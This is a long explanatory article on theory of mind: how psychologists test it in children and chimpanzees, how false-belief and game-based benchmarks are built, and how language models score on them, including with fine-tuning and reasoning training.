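# Theory of mind in language models, and whether fine-tuning on narrow social scenarios improves it

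## What theory of mind is, and what would count as improving it

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict what they will do. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then, much more often, in young children. More recently, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have also tried to raise the scores by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small, specialised set of examples, such as stories about people with mistaken beliefs or rounds of a game against an opponent. Scores on the trained exercise usually go up, but it is much harder to tell whether the model now handles other social situations better or has only learned the exercise.

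The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They defined an individual as having a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this a theory because nobody can observe beliefs or intentions directly, only infer them, and because the inferred states can be used to predict behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. They stopped each tape near the end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They thought she had understood what the actor wanted and what he knew, but conceded that this experiment could not rule out two simpler explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and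 picked the photograph that completed it, or picked what she would have done herself. Ruling out simpler explanations has been difficult in research on theory of mind ever since.

### The Sally-Anne task

Commentators on that paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw how to make the test stricter. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) summarizes the argument. Suppose one animal expects another to search the basket for food. The first animal may be attributing a belief to the other, or it may just know that the food is in the basket. The two explanations give different predictions only when the other animal is wrong about where the food is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this principle in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it in 1985 into what is now the standard version.

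In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, testers ask the child where Sally thinks the marble is. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally last saw the marble there and did not see Anne move it. A child who answers with the marble's actual location says "the box". Four-year-olds tend to get this right, while younger children tend to get it wrong. Testers usually also ask where the marble really is, to check that the child has followed the story.

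That is a first-order question because it concerns one character's belief about the world. A second-order question concerns a belief about a belief, as in "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" In the standard story the answer is again the basket, so a test-taker can ignore the words "does Anne think" and still answer correctly. The answers differ if Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the marble and Anne doesn't notice. Sally then correctly thinks the marble is in the box, while Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Each further "thinks that" adds one to the order, and a plain question of fact has order zero. Premack and Woodruff suggested that about four levels of embedding are enough to make people uncomfortable.

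The reasoning behind the Sally-Anne task can be stated as two general criteria for a valid test, which *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) adopts from earlier literature. The test-taker must attribute a mental state that differs from its own, and no easier process should be able to account for its success. The Sally-Anne task meets the first criterion by design. Most of the dispute about language models concerns the second. A story written to a fixed plan is likely to allow several shortcuts, which are surface rules that give the right answer without tracking who believes what.

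Bloom and German thought psychologists should stop using the false-belief task as the test of theory of mind, for two reasons. One is that passing takes other abilities as well. The child has to follow two characters through a narrative, remember both where the object was and where it is, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look and not where she should. Their best evidence is a task with no beliefs in it. The tester photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this too, so their failure with Sally cannot safely be put down to trouble with beliefs. Older autistic children pass the photograph task and fail the Sally-Anne task, which does point to a difficulty with belief in particular. (The same comparison is available to anyone testing a language model: keep the structure of the story, take out the minds, and see whether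 the errors remain.)

The other reason is that a child can fail the Sally-Anne task and still understand a good deal about minds. Bloom and German cite an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched an attractive toy being put on a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent. When the children later asked for help getting it down, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards the shelf if the parent had not seen where it went. They were sensitive to what another person knew about two years before most children pass the Sally-Anne task.

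They did not want to abolish the task, because they thought success was informative even if failure may reveal little about a child's understanding. A chimpanzee that passed, they argued, would be big news. This seems right for a test-taker who has not practised. But a language model has very likely been trained on many retellings of the Sally-Anne story, and de Haan and colleagues wrote new variants of one published test because the originals might have been in newer models' training data. A model fine-tuned on false-belief stories has practised by definition, so its success on another such story is weak evidence of any wider ability.

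### Belief, prediction and choice

The term "theory of mind" covers three abilities, and much confusion comes from treating a measurement of one as a measurement of the others. *Thought-bubbles help children with autism acquire an alternative* (Wellman, Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 2002) has an example that distinguishes them. "She doesn't know the song" describes what is in someone's mind, "She'll sing the wrong tune" predicts what she will do, and "To make her happy I'll choose a different song" is a choice based on the other two.

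Children can learn to predict what someone will do without being able to state the belief that explains it. Wellman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which John Swettenham and others taught eight autistic children to treat beliefs as photographs slotted into a manikin's head. After the teaching, seven of the eight passed a Sally-Anne test that asked where Sally would look, but during the teaching none had consistently managed the questions about what Sally thought. A test that asked only where Sally would look would not have revealed this difference.

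Choice can also diverge from the other two. A person may predict someone's move perfectly and still respond badly, perhaps because they miscalculate the payoffs. They may also respond well without predicting anything. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, a self-interested player should defect whatever the other player does.

### Social dilemmas

Researchers often study choice using social dilemmas, games in which doing what is best for each player individually can leave all of them worse off. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. The table gives the points, with player A's first.

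| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best response is the action that gives A the most points, given what A expects B to do. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better either way. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting therefore earns 1 + *p* more, which is above zero for any *p*. B has the same payoffs, so if both players choose their best response, each gets 1 point, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

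Because *p* makes no difference to the decision, a player can defect in a single round without thinking about the other player at all, which matters when the game is used to study theory of mind. Cooperation doesn't show that a player has misjudged the opponent, either. Someone who values each of B's points at more than two-thirds of a point of their own does better by cooperating whatever B does, so a cooperative move may reflect what the player values rather than what they predict.

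When the game is repeated, the best strategy depends on the opponent. Over ten rounds against an opponent who cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, constant defection scores 5 + 9 = 14 points and constant cooperation scores 30. (Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last scores 32, if the opponent really does just copy.) Against an opponent who always defects, constant cooperation scores 0 and constant defection scores 10. A player therefore benefits from working out which opponent they face. Opponent modelling means inferring from past moves how another player chooses, and predicting their next move.

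Other games differ from the prisoner's dilemma in how the best response depends on the other player:

- In a stag hunt, the best response to cooperation is to cooperate and the best response to defection is to defect, so everything depends on what a player expects (with 2 in place of the 5s in the table, A should cooperate if *p* is above one half).
- In snowdrift, it pays to do the opposite of the other player, because two defectors get the worst outcome of all.
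- In harmony, also called prisoner's delight, cooperating pays more whatever the other player does, so there is no real dilemma and a player who defects is throwing points away.
- In a public goods game, several players decide how much to put into a common pot that is multiplied and shared equally: if four players hold 10 coins each and the pot doubles, every coin given returns only half a coin to the giver, although all four would finish with 20 if everyone gave everything.

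### What fine-tuning changes in a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Typing instructions to a model doesn't change its weights, but fine-tuning does, and the change persists into every later conversation.

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs an input, such as a story and a question, with the output the trainers want. The procedure adjusts the weights to make that output more probable, by lowering −log *P*(answer | input) summed over the examples. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, did this with 3,200 questions about stories. Their target answers were typically a single word or phrase, such as the name of a container, and included no reasoning. Training of this kind favors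 any change to the weights that makes the correct answers more probable, whether or not the change involves tracking what the characters believe.

Lu and colleagues let all of the weights change, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. It replaces a large table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, thin table and *A* a short, wide one, and training changes only *B* and *A*. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 (eight columns in *B*, eight rows in *A*) needs 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. LoRA limits how the weights can change but doesn't set the training goal, so trainers can combine it with supervised answers or with rewards.

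In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answer instead of copying one, usually after a reasoning trace, which is the text it produces before the final answer. A program then scores the answer by a rule, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Lu and colleagues also trained models this way, scoring the layout and the final answer but not whether the reasoning made sense. They gave 1 point for the required layout and subtracted 1 otherwise, then gave 2 for a correct answer and subtracted 2 otherwise. A correct answer in the right layout therefore earned 3, a wrong answer in the right layout −1, and anything in the wrong layout −3.

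The need for a rule also helps explain why the training scenarios are so narrow. A program can check whether a model answered "basket", and it can count points in a game, but it cannot easily check whether a reply to a grieving friend was tactful. A higher score after such training also doesn't show what has improved. De Haan and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed reasoning models' gains to more reliably finding answers the original model could already reach some of the time. That is still an improvement for users, though it is different from acquiring a new ability.

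### How far a gain carries

Transfer is improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks, so a claim of transfer is not very informative unless it specifies how they differ. In an experiment by Swettenham, which Wellman and colleagues also describe, autistic children repeatedly worked through a computer version of the Sally-Anne task, with corrections, until they had largely mastered it. They then solved the same problem with dolls called Sally and Anne, which would have looked like success if testing had stopped there, but they consistently failed several other tasks. Swettenham suspected that they had learned a rule like "look in the container where the ball isn't", which always works with two containers and one move.

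The table sets out a rough scale from near to far, for a model trained on first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories.

| What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|
| New items from the same template | Tom leaves a key in a drawer and Eva moves it to a jar |
| Deeper nesting | A third-order question: what Tom thinks Eva thinks Sally thinks |
| New question format | "Does Sally know where the marble is?" in place of "where" |
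| New dataset | Belief stories that other researchers wrote or generated |
| New kind of task | Explaining a sarcastic remark, or predicting a move in a game |
| Live interaction | A conversation or game with a partner who reacts |

At any of these distances, a test counts only if it is held out, meaning that its items, format or whole dataset stayed out of training. Even held-out tests vary in how much they differ from the training data. Lu and colleagues trained on questions up to the third order and tested on the fourth, but the same script generated both sets of stories, so a shortcut built into the script could work on both. They also tested on ToMi, a dataset from another research group. Its stories, like the training stories, involve objects that move while someone is away, so the test is closer to the training data than "new dataset" suggests. A version of some stories retells the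 same events in natural prose, which changes the wording but not the underlying structure.

Studies of human learners have faced the same problem for decades. In 2003 Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg found that three- and four-year-olds improved on false-belief tests after training on false beliefs, and also after training on sentences that report speech, most of them direct quotations such as "The boy says, 'I kissed Grover.'" In *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues point out a flaw in this and four other studies of how grammar helps children reason about beliefs. The final tests used the grammar being studied, which embeds one clause in another, as in "she thinks it's her book", so the children may simply have understood the questions better. Hale and Tager-Flusberg's training sentences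 included only two genuine cases of this grammar, which leaves the cause of their result uncertain. Thomsen and colleagues kept it out of the tests in their own experiment with 76 three-year-olds. Children trained on sentences like "I thought the book was in the drawer" still gained more than those who did the same activities with simple clauses, but the advantage of "she thought" sentences over simple clauses was not significant. *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind* (1996) reports that three-year-olds who practised on desire and perception improved on false belief, which is a more surprising kind of transfer.

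The evidence is weaker for autistic children. Wellman and colleagues taught ten of them to picture beliefs as cartoon thought-bubbles. Correct answers rose from 25 to 80 per cent on a test similar to the training (another moved object, with toy bears) and from 30 to 70 per cent on two less similar tests. The study had no untrained comparison group and no follow-up weeks later. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 22 randomised trials with 695 participants in *A review of evidence on the use of interventions* (2014). The reviewers found some evidence that teaching can instil theory of mind or related skills, but little that the skills last or carry over to new settings, and they rated the evidence as low or very low in quality. *Beyond intervention into daily life* (Carruthers, Pickles and colleagues, 2020) is more encouraging, with some generalisation in eight of nine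 trials. However, those programmes taught early social communication, and the count includes only trials where the initial teaching had worked. *Does Theory of Mind Training Enhance Empathy in Autism?* describes a trial that looked at behaviour directly. Young people who took a theory-of-mind course responded with more empathy afterwards, while those on the waiting list did not. In earlier results from the same trial, their parents had reported no change in general social skills.

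## Tests with written stories: how they work and how models score

Most of the evidence on theory of mind in language models comes from story tests based on the Sally-Anne task. The model reads a short story or conversation and then answers questions about what the characters believe, know or want. A program usually marks only the final answer. To interpret a score, readers therefore need to know where the stories come from and how strict the marking is.

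### How the main tests are built

ToMi (2019) stays closest to the original task. A script fills a template with names, rooms, objects and containers, and the result reads like this invented item:

> Noor and Felix are in the garage. The torch is in the toolbox. Noor leaves the garage. Felix moves the torch to the bucket. Where will Noor look for the torch?

The answer is the toolbox. In other stories Noor stays and watches the move, so the answer is the bucket. Psychologists call these true-belief items. They matter because a model that always named the first container would get every false-belief item right and every true-belief item wrong. ToMi also has second-order questions and factual questions. Its designers wanted to remove answer patterns that had let programs pass earlier tests, as Chung, Chan and colleagues note in *Jev-ToM* (2026).

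Hi-ToM (2023) takes the same kind of story up to the fourth order:

> Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dev are in the kitchen. The melon is in the crate. Ada leaves. Ben moves the melon to the fridge and leaves. Cleo moves it to the sink and leaves. Dev moves it to the oven. Where does Ada think Ben thinks Cleo thinks Dev thinks the melon is?

The answer is the crate, where everyone could see the melon when Ada left. She doesn't know what happened afterwards, so her outdated belief determines the answer, and a model could ignore the other three names. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of Hi-ToM's deepest questions can be simplified in a similar way. In 45 of the 120 stories, the characters also make claims to one another about where the object is, which makes their beliefs harder to track.

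FANToM (2023) replaces the moving object with information that comes up in conversation. Suppose Tess, Omar and Lin are chatting about pets. Omar leaves to take a phone call, and while he is away Tess mentions that her new dog is afraid of stairs. Omar comes back and the talk turns to holidays. The questions might then cover what Omar believes about the dog and stairs, whether he knows what Tess said, and who in the group does know. All the answers depend on Omar having been out of the room. Under the strictest marking, a model earns credit for a conversation only if it gets every related question right, so it earns none if it says that Omar doesn't know and then lists him among those who do. The conversations are also much longer than ToMi's stories. In the samples that *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) translated into four other languages, the English versions averaged 636 words for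 FANToM and 51 for ToMi.

Two other tests cover more than knowledge and location. OpenToM (2024) gives its characters personalities and preferences, and some of its questions are about their psychological states. ToMATO (2025) uses conversations between role-playing language models that also write down their characters' private thoughts. A character might think "I want to go home, but I don't want to offend her" and say "Goodness, is it eleven already?" The answer to a question about what the character wants comes from the private thought.

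ExploreToM (2024) generates stories adversarially. A program builds sequences of actions such as entering, leaving, moving an object and telling someone something, and tracks who knows what at each step. It searches for sequences that a particular model gets wrong, and a language model turns them into prose.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is much broader. It adapts 46 kinds of task, most of them from developmental psychology, into short scenes with four possible answers. Some are very simple, such as the "yummy-yucky" task, which checks whether the test-taker understands that someone else may like a food it doesn't. GPT-5.1 drafted most of the items from human examples, and trained annotators checked them.

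| Test | Material | Size | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Moved objects, up to second order | 5,994 test questions | Open-ended |
| Hi-ToM | Moved objects, up to fourth order | 600 questions on 120 stories | 15 options |
| FANToM | Conversations that people join and leave | 256 conversations | Options, lists, free text |
| OpenToM | Characters with personalities and preferences | 16,008 questions on 696 stories | 2 or 3 options |
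| ToMATO | Role-played conversations with private thoughts | 1,396 questions in Chung and colleagues' subset | 4 options |
| ExploreToM | Stories selected because a model fails them | 13,309 questions on 619 stories in the released sample | Open-ended, yes/no |
| CogToM | 46 kinds of task | 8,513 items | 4 options |

The answer keys for Hi-ToM and ToMi contain mistakes. Hi-ToM includes each question twice, in two prompt formats, and You et al. found that for 138 of the 600 questions the two copies have different official answers. A model that gave the same answer to both copies could therefore score at most 88.5 per cent on the full release. They also wrote a rule-based solver for ToMi's second-order questions. It agreed with the official answer on all 550 questions that ToMi classes as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68 per cent of the 1,448 classed as not requiring it.

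### The early dispute

The first results are dated because they come from models several generations old, but the argument they started continues.

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tasks. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5, solved 93 per cent, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares to the level of a nine-year-old. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language. The 2024 journal version used a much stricter test of 40 tasks, each with true-belief controls and mirror-image versions. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight variants right. The same GPT-3.5 model solved only 20 per cent of these tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about the level of a six-year-old.

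Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had replied within weeks of the first version of Kosinski's paper by changing small details of its stories. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate". It also failed when the woman could not read, when a trusted friend had told her what was inside, and when she had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. Anyone who understands why a label misleads people should also understand that it cannot mislead someone who is looking at the popcorn.

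Natalie Shapira and colleagues argued this more broadly in a 2023 paper named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language. They too found that small changes made models fail questions they had previously answered correctly.

In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with human adults on five kinds of test, including false beliefs, hints and irony. GPT-4 generally matched or beat the human participants, except at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing a key fact. Llama 2 scored higher than people on that test, but follow-up questions showed that its advantage was illusory. It was probably biased towards saying that the speaker hadn't known, which is the right answer whenever there is a faux pas. GPT-4 failed because it tended not to commit to a conclusion, even when it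 could make the inference.

The ExploreToM paper reported the worst failures in December 2024, with accuracy as low as 9 per cent for GPT-4o and 0 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts such models slightly above chance on the test, so the lowest figures are probably for the hardest sets of stories rather than averages. The method also produces low scores by design, because its search keeps the stories a model gets wrong. The results show that failures exist and are easy to find, which is enough to support Ullman's argument, but they don't show how often a model would fail on stories that hadn't been selected.

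### Reasoning models and altered stories

In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues published a study of models trained to write a reasoning trace before answering. They tested DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting, and Claude with thinking on and off. Full marks required a correct answer and a correct explanation.

The classic tests no longer distinguished these models much. Every model scored full marks on first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on the second-order ones. Claude did just as well on both with its thinking off. On a test that combines nested intentions with memory for a long story, Claude scored 100 per cent with thinking and 92 per cent without.

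De Haan and colleagues wrote seven new stories, each with a different alteration following Ullman's principles, and asked two questions about each. On five of the stories, Claude scored 10 out of 10 points with thinking and 7 without it. R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label, and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Claude without thinking answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes because the label would override his memory. It corrected itself when the experimenters asked "Why?"

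De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the models already had most of the necessary skills and that odd wording caused their errors. If so, the failures Ullman found did not show that the ability was missing, and reasoning training mainly makes models more reliable. The comparison between Claude's two settings fits this interpretation. The self-correction is weaker evidence, because "Why?" also hints that something was wrong, and Claude's reply began by agreeing that the question was justified.

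None of the models solved the remaining two alterations. In one, Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it *onto* a suitcase. When Adu comes home and walks into the room, the intended answer is that he will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. The models answered "the chest", and Claude's reasoning described the story as a classic false-belief task. The other story uses a transparent bag and an aquarium. GPT-5 earned half marks on it and the other models earned none. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the scene. Their suggestion is supported by the fact that most of the models had no trouble with a see-through shoe box in a story that spelled out "so you can see what is inside". But the flower story also stresses that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and a human reader might well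 think the question is about what he expects as he opens the door. The study gives no human scores for these stories, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the models rather than the stories.

De Haan and colleagues also reprinted benchmark results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues had collected in 2025. One of the benchmarks is a version of ToMi with less formulaic wording, and its results split in a way that the averages hide. (The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers.)

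| Model | False-belief items correct (%) | True-belief items correct (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |

As o3-mini reasoned for longer, its score on false beliefs rose from 62.5 per cent to nearly perfect, but its average score did not change because it also became more likely to answer that the character was mistaken when the character had seen everything. In contrast, o1 improved slightly on true beliefs with more effort. Errors in ToMi's answer key may account for some of the low true-belief scores, but they can't easily explain why a model does worse on the same items when it reasons for longer.

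Some reasoning models do better than GPT-4o under FANToM's strict marking, but not all do. OpenAI's o1-preview got every question right for 44 per cent of the conversations and R1 for 38 per cent, against 11 per cent for GPT-4o. o3-mini at high effort scored 2 per cent.

### Base, instruct and reasoning versions compared

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) studied the same imbalance under much tighter control. They tested 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and compared three stages of training. A base model has only learned to continue text, an instruct version has been trained further to follow requests, and a reasoning version has learned to write reasoning traces.

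Their stories came from an earlier experiment by Sean Trott and colleagues. In one, Ed puts his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study either while he watches or while he isn't looking. The text breaks off at "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or at "Ed goes to get the keys from the". Kouwenhoven and colleagues calculated which location the model gave a higher probability as the next word. The test had 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, for a total of 192 items. The versions also varied which place the text mentions first. For the models with public training data, the researchers also checked that the data didn't contain these items.

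Larger models did better on false-belief items and worse on true-belief items, but the wording made a bigger difference than size. In three sizes of the open model OLMo 2, tested at the end of initial training, the word "thinks" raised scores on false-belief items and lowered them on true-belief items. Guessing at random would score 50 per cent.

| Correct answers (%) | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 32 billion |
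|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 69 | 19 | 35 |

The 13-billion-parameter model would have scored 94 per cent on a test that used only the standard false-belief question, worded with "thinks". When the same question was about a character who had watched the move, the model was right 19 per cent of the time.

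Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this to how people use the verb "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" often implies that Bo may not have gone, since otherwise "knows" would be the natural choice. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to treat a belief as mistaken whenever the text says "thinks". To test this, they took the difference in internal activations between the two wordings and added it to the 7-billion-parameter instruct model while it processed stories with "goes to get". Its accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, as the explanation predicts. In Trott's original experiment, adults answered 83 per cent of the false-belief items correctly and found the true-belief items somewhat harder. Since adults show a mild form of the same imbalance, the imbalance alone does not show that the models lack any grasp of belief.

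Further training raised overall accuracy more for the reasoning versions than for the instruct versions. The instruct versions also became somewhat less dependent on the word "thinks" in false-belief stories, while the reasoning versions became more dependent on it and less accurate on true-belief stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that reasoning training specialises a model for explicit false-belief questions but reduces its wider robustness.

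This does not necessarily contradict de Haan and colleagues, who found reasoning models more robust, because the two studies measured different things. Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning first, and the study measured how the training changed their immediate response. The reasoning versions they tested also came from only two model families. De Haan and colleagues let the models reason, but on very few stories, most of which a model gets wrong if it trusts a misleading label. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that next-word scoring is not the only cause of the imbalance, because o1 and o3-mini wrote out their reasoning and still did far worse on true beliefs. The most reasonable reading is that reasoning helps a model notice details that a hasty answer would miss, and that in some models it also strengthens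 the expectation that a story about beliefs will contain a false one. Both effects would raise scores on a test without true-belief items.

### Scores in 2026

In October 2026 You and colleagues published results for four recent models on HopToM, a test they designed so that each level of a nested question depends on a different event. In its main questions, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, Amy's belief about the cake, her belief about Ben's belief, and so on down the chain each go back to a separate moment in the story. The models answered these questions directly, in their own words:

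| Correct answers (%) | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

With extended thinking, the four models scored much higher on the prose versions of the stories, averaging 60.5 per cent at the fourth order and 57.9 per cent at the fifth. The direct-answer scores therefore understate what these models can do when they have time to work through a story. In a small trial with three stories, human participants answered 33 per cent of the main questions correctly, and only about 9 per cent at the fourth and fifth orders, though they could not reread the text. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability people have.

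When You and colleagues analysed the wrong answers of two smaller open-weight models, they found that many were correct answers to a shallower question. On fourth-order questions, this was true of 75 per cent of Gemma 4 31B's errors and half of Qwen3-32B's.

The same four models also took the older Hi-ToM test, with a prompt to reason step by step. GPT-6 Sol scored 80.3 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 79.8, Gemini 3 Flash 70.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 62.5. Given the contradictions in the answer key, the top two may have little room left to improve on this test.

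The most recent figures for several other tests come from Chung and colleagues, also in October 2026, who tested GPT-5.6 Luna on subsets with a fixed choice of answers. It scored 81.9 per cent on ToMATO, 81.5 on CogToM, 72.2 on FANToM, 70.9 on ToMi and 57.6 on OpenToM. FANToM and ToMi offered only two options in this version, so guessing would earn 50 per cent, and the FANToM figure isn't comparable with the strict scores above. Oddly, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6 per cent across nine tests, slightly more than Luna's 70.9. Chung and colleagues say they cannot rule out earlier exposure to these public tests, and Chan and colleagues found that some models reproduced ToMi's story patterns and even whole items, though none reproduced FANToM's. But exposure would not obviously favour the older model, and other comparisons show steady progress over the same period, so the ranking deserves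 little weight until somebody replicates it.

In Tong and colleagues' January 2026 results on CogToM, Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80 per cent. Accuracy clustered between 90 and 100 per cent on the kinds of task used in earlier benchmarks, so those tasks are almost useless for ranking new models. Models did surprisingly badly on some easier tasks. Median accuracy was about 20 per cent on tasks about what another person can see, although the human annotators agreed on all the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on hidden emotions, which children master late, but 62 per cent on a task they master early, judging whether someone who has looked at a thing knows what it is.

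Tong and colleagues suspect that models learn emotional language from text but lack the grounding in perception that children start from. They may be right, but the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and intermediate steps help when working out what is visible from the other side of a table. One of the perspective tasks also has only five original scenes, which a script varies by swapping in new nouns, so a model that misreads one layout will fail many items.

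### What a correct answer shows

One correct answer about one story shows very little, because the model could have guessed or followed a fixed habit. Matched stories are much better evidence. If a model answers correctly both when Noor leaves and when she stays, and whether the question says "thinks" or "looks", then neither a fixed habit nor the word "thinks" can explain its success. Each new variant rules out another shortcut, although nobody can be sure that they have thought of every one.

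A model's answer to a question about a story shows only part of what it has worked out about the characters. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Bob leaves before Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet record that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket, even though he doesn't know she moved it. The researchers had models list the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 stories. The best model scored 62 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, after a check against human annotations of 21 other stories, so part of the shortfall may be disagreement about which beliefs are worth listing.

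A model can also be right about what a character believes and still wrongly predict what the character will do. SimpleToM, another test that Chung and colleagues used, includes questions about what a character knows, what the character will do and whether that action is reasonable. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 49.7 per cent overall, about what guessing would give, since each question has two options.

The characters in a story also never respond to the model. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the third-party observer in a story test with the participant in a game. The model's answer about Noor doesn't change where she looks next, so the test cannot show whether the model would revise its view of her after she did something unexpected, or choose well if its own outcome depended on her.

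## Tests in games: whether models infer another player's strategy

In a game, unlike a story test, a model has to act on what it expects the other player to do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models "broken" because they measure only whether a model can predict others. The paper calls this ability literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to a particular partner functional theory of mind. Testers can usually assume that a person who can predict a partner will also adapt to them, since someone who expects rock will play paper, but Riemer and colleagues argue that testers can't assume this about a language model.

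Their argument grew out of a surprising result from having models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who noticed the pattern could score nearly 100. The table shows how often each player predicted the opponent's move, and how many points per round it lost compared with perfect play. By that measure, choosing at random loses 1 point per round on average.

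| Player | Correct predictions (%) | Points lost per round | Points it would have lost by acting on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 correctly predicted its opponent's next move but still mixed its own moves almost evenly. Even mixing is the game's equilibrium strategy, and it is reasonable against an unfamiliar opponent because no opponent can exploit it, but it makes little sense against one that has played rock fifty times in a row.

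Elif Akata and colleagues had already tried to fix this by prompting GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. In one of their games, the battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same event but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 adapted to a partner who alternated between the events only when given this prompt. Riemer and colleagues tried the same kind of prompt and found that a large gap remained. Even when they told Llama 3 70B what the opponent was about to play, it lost 0.24 points per round at rock-paper-scissors, about three times the simple program's loss.

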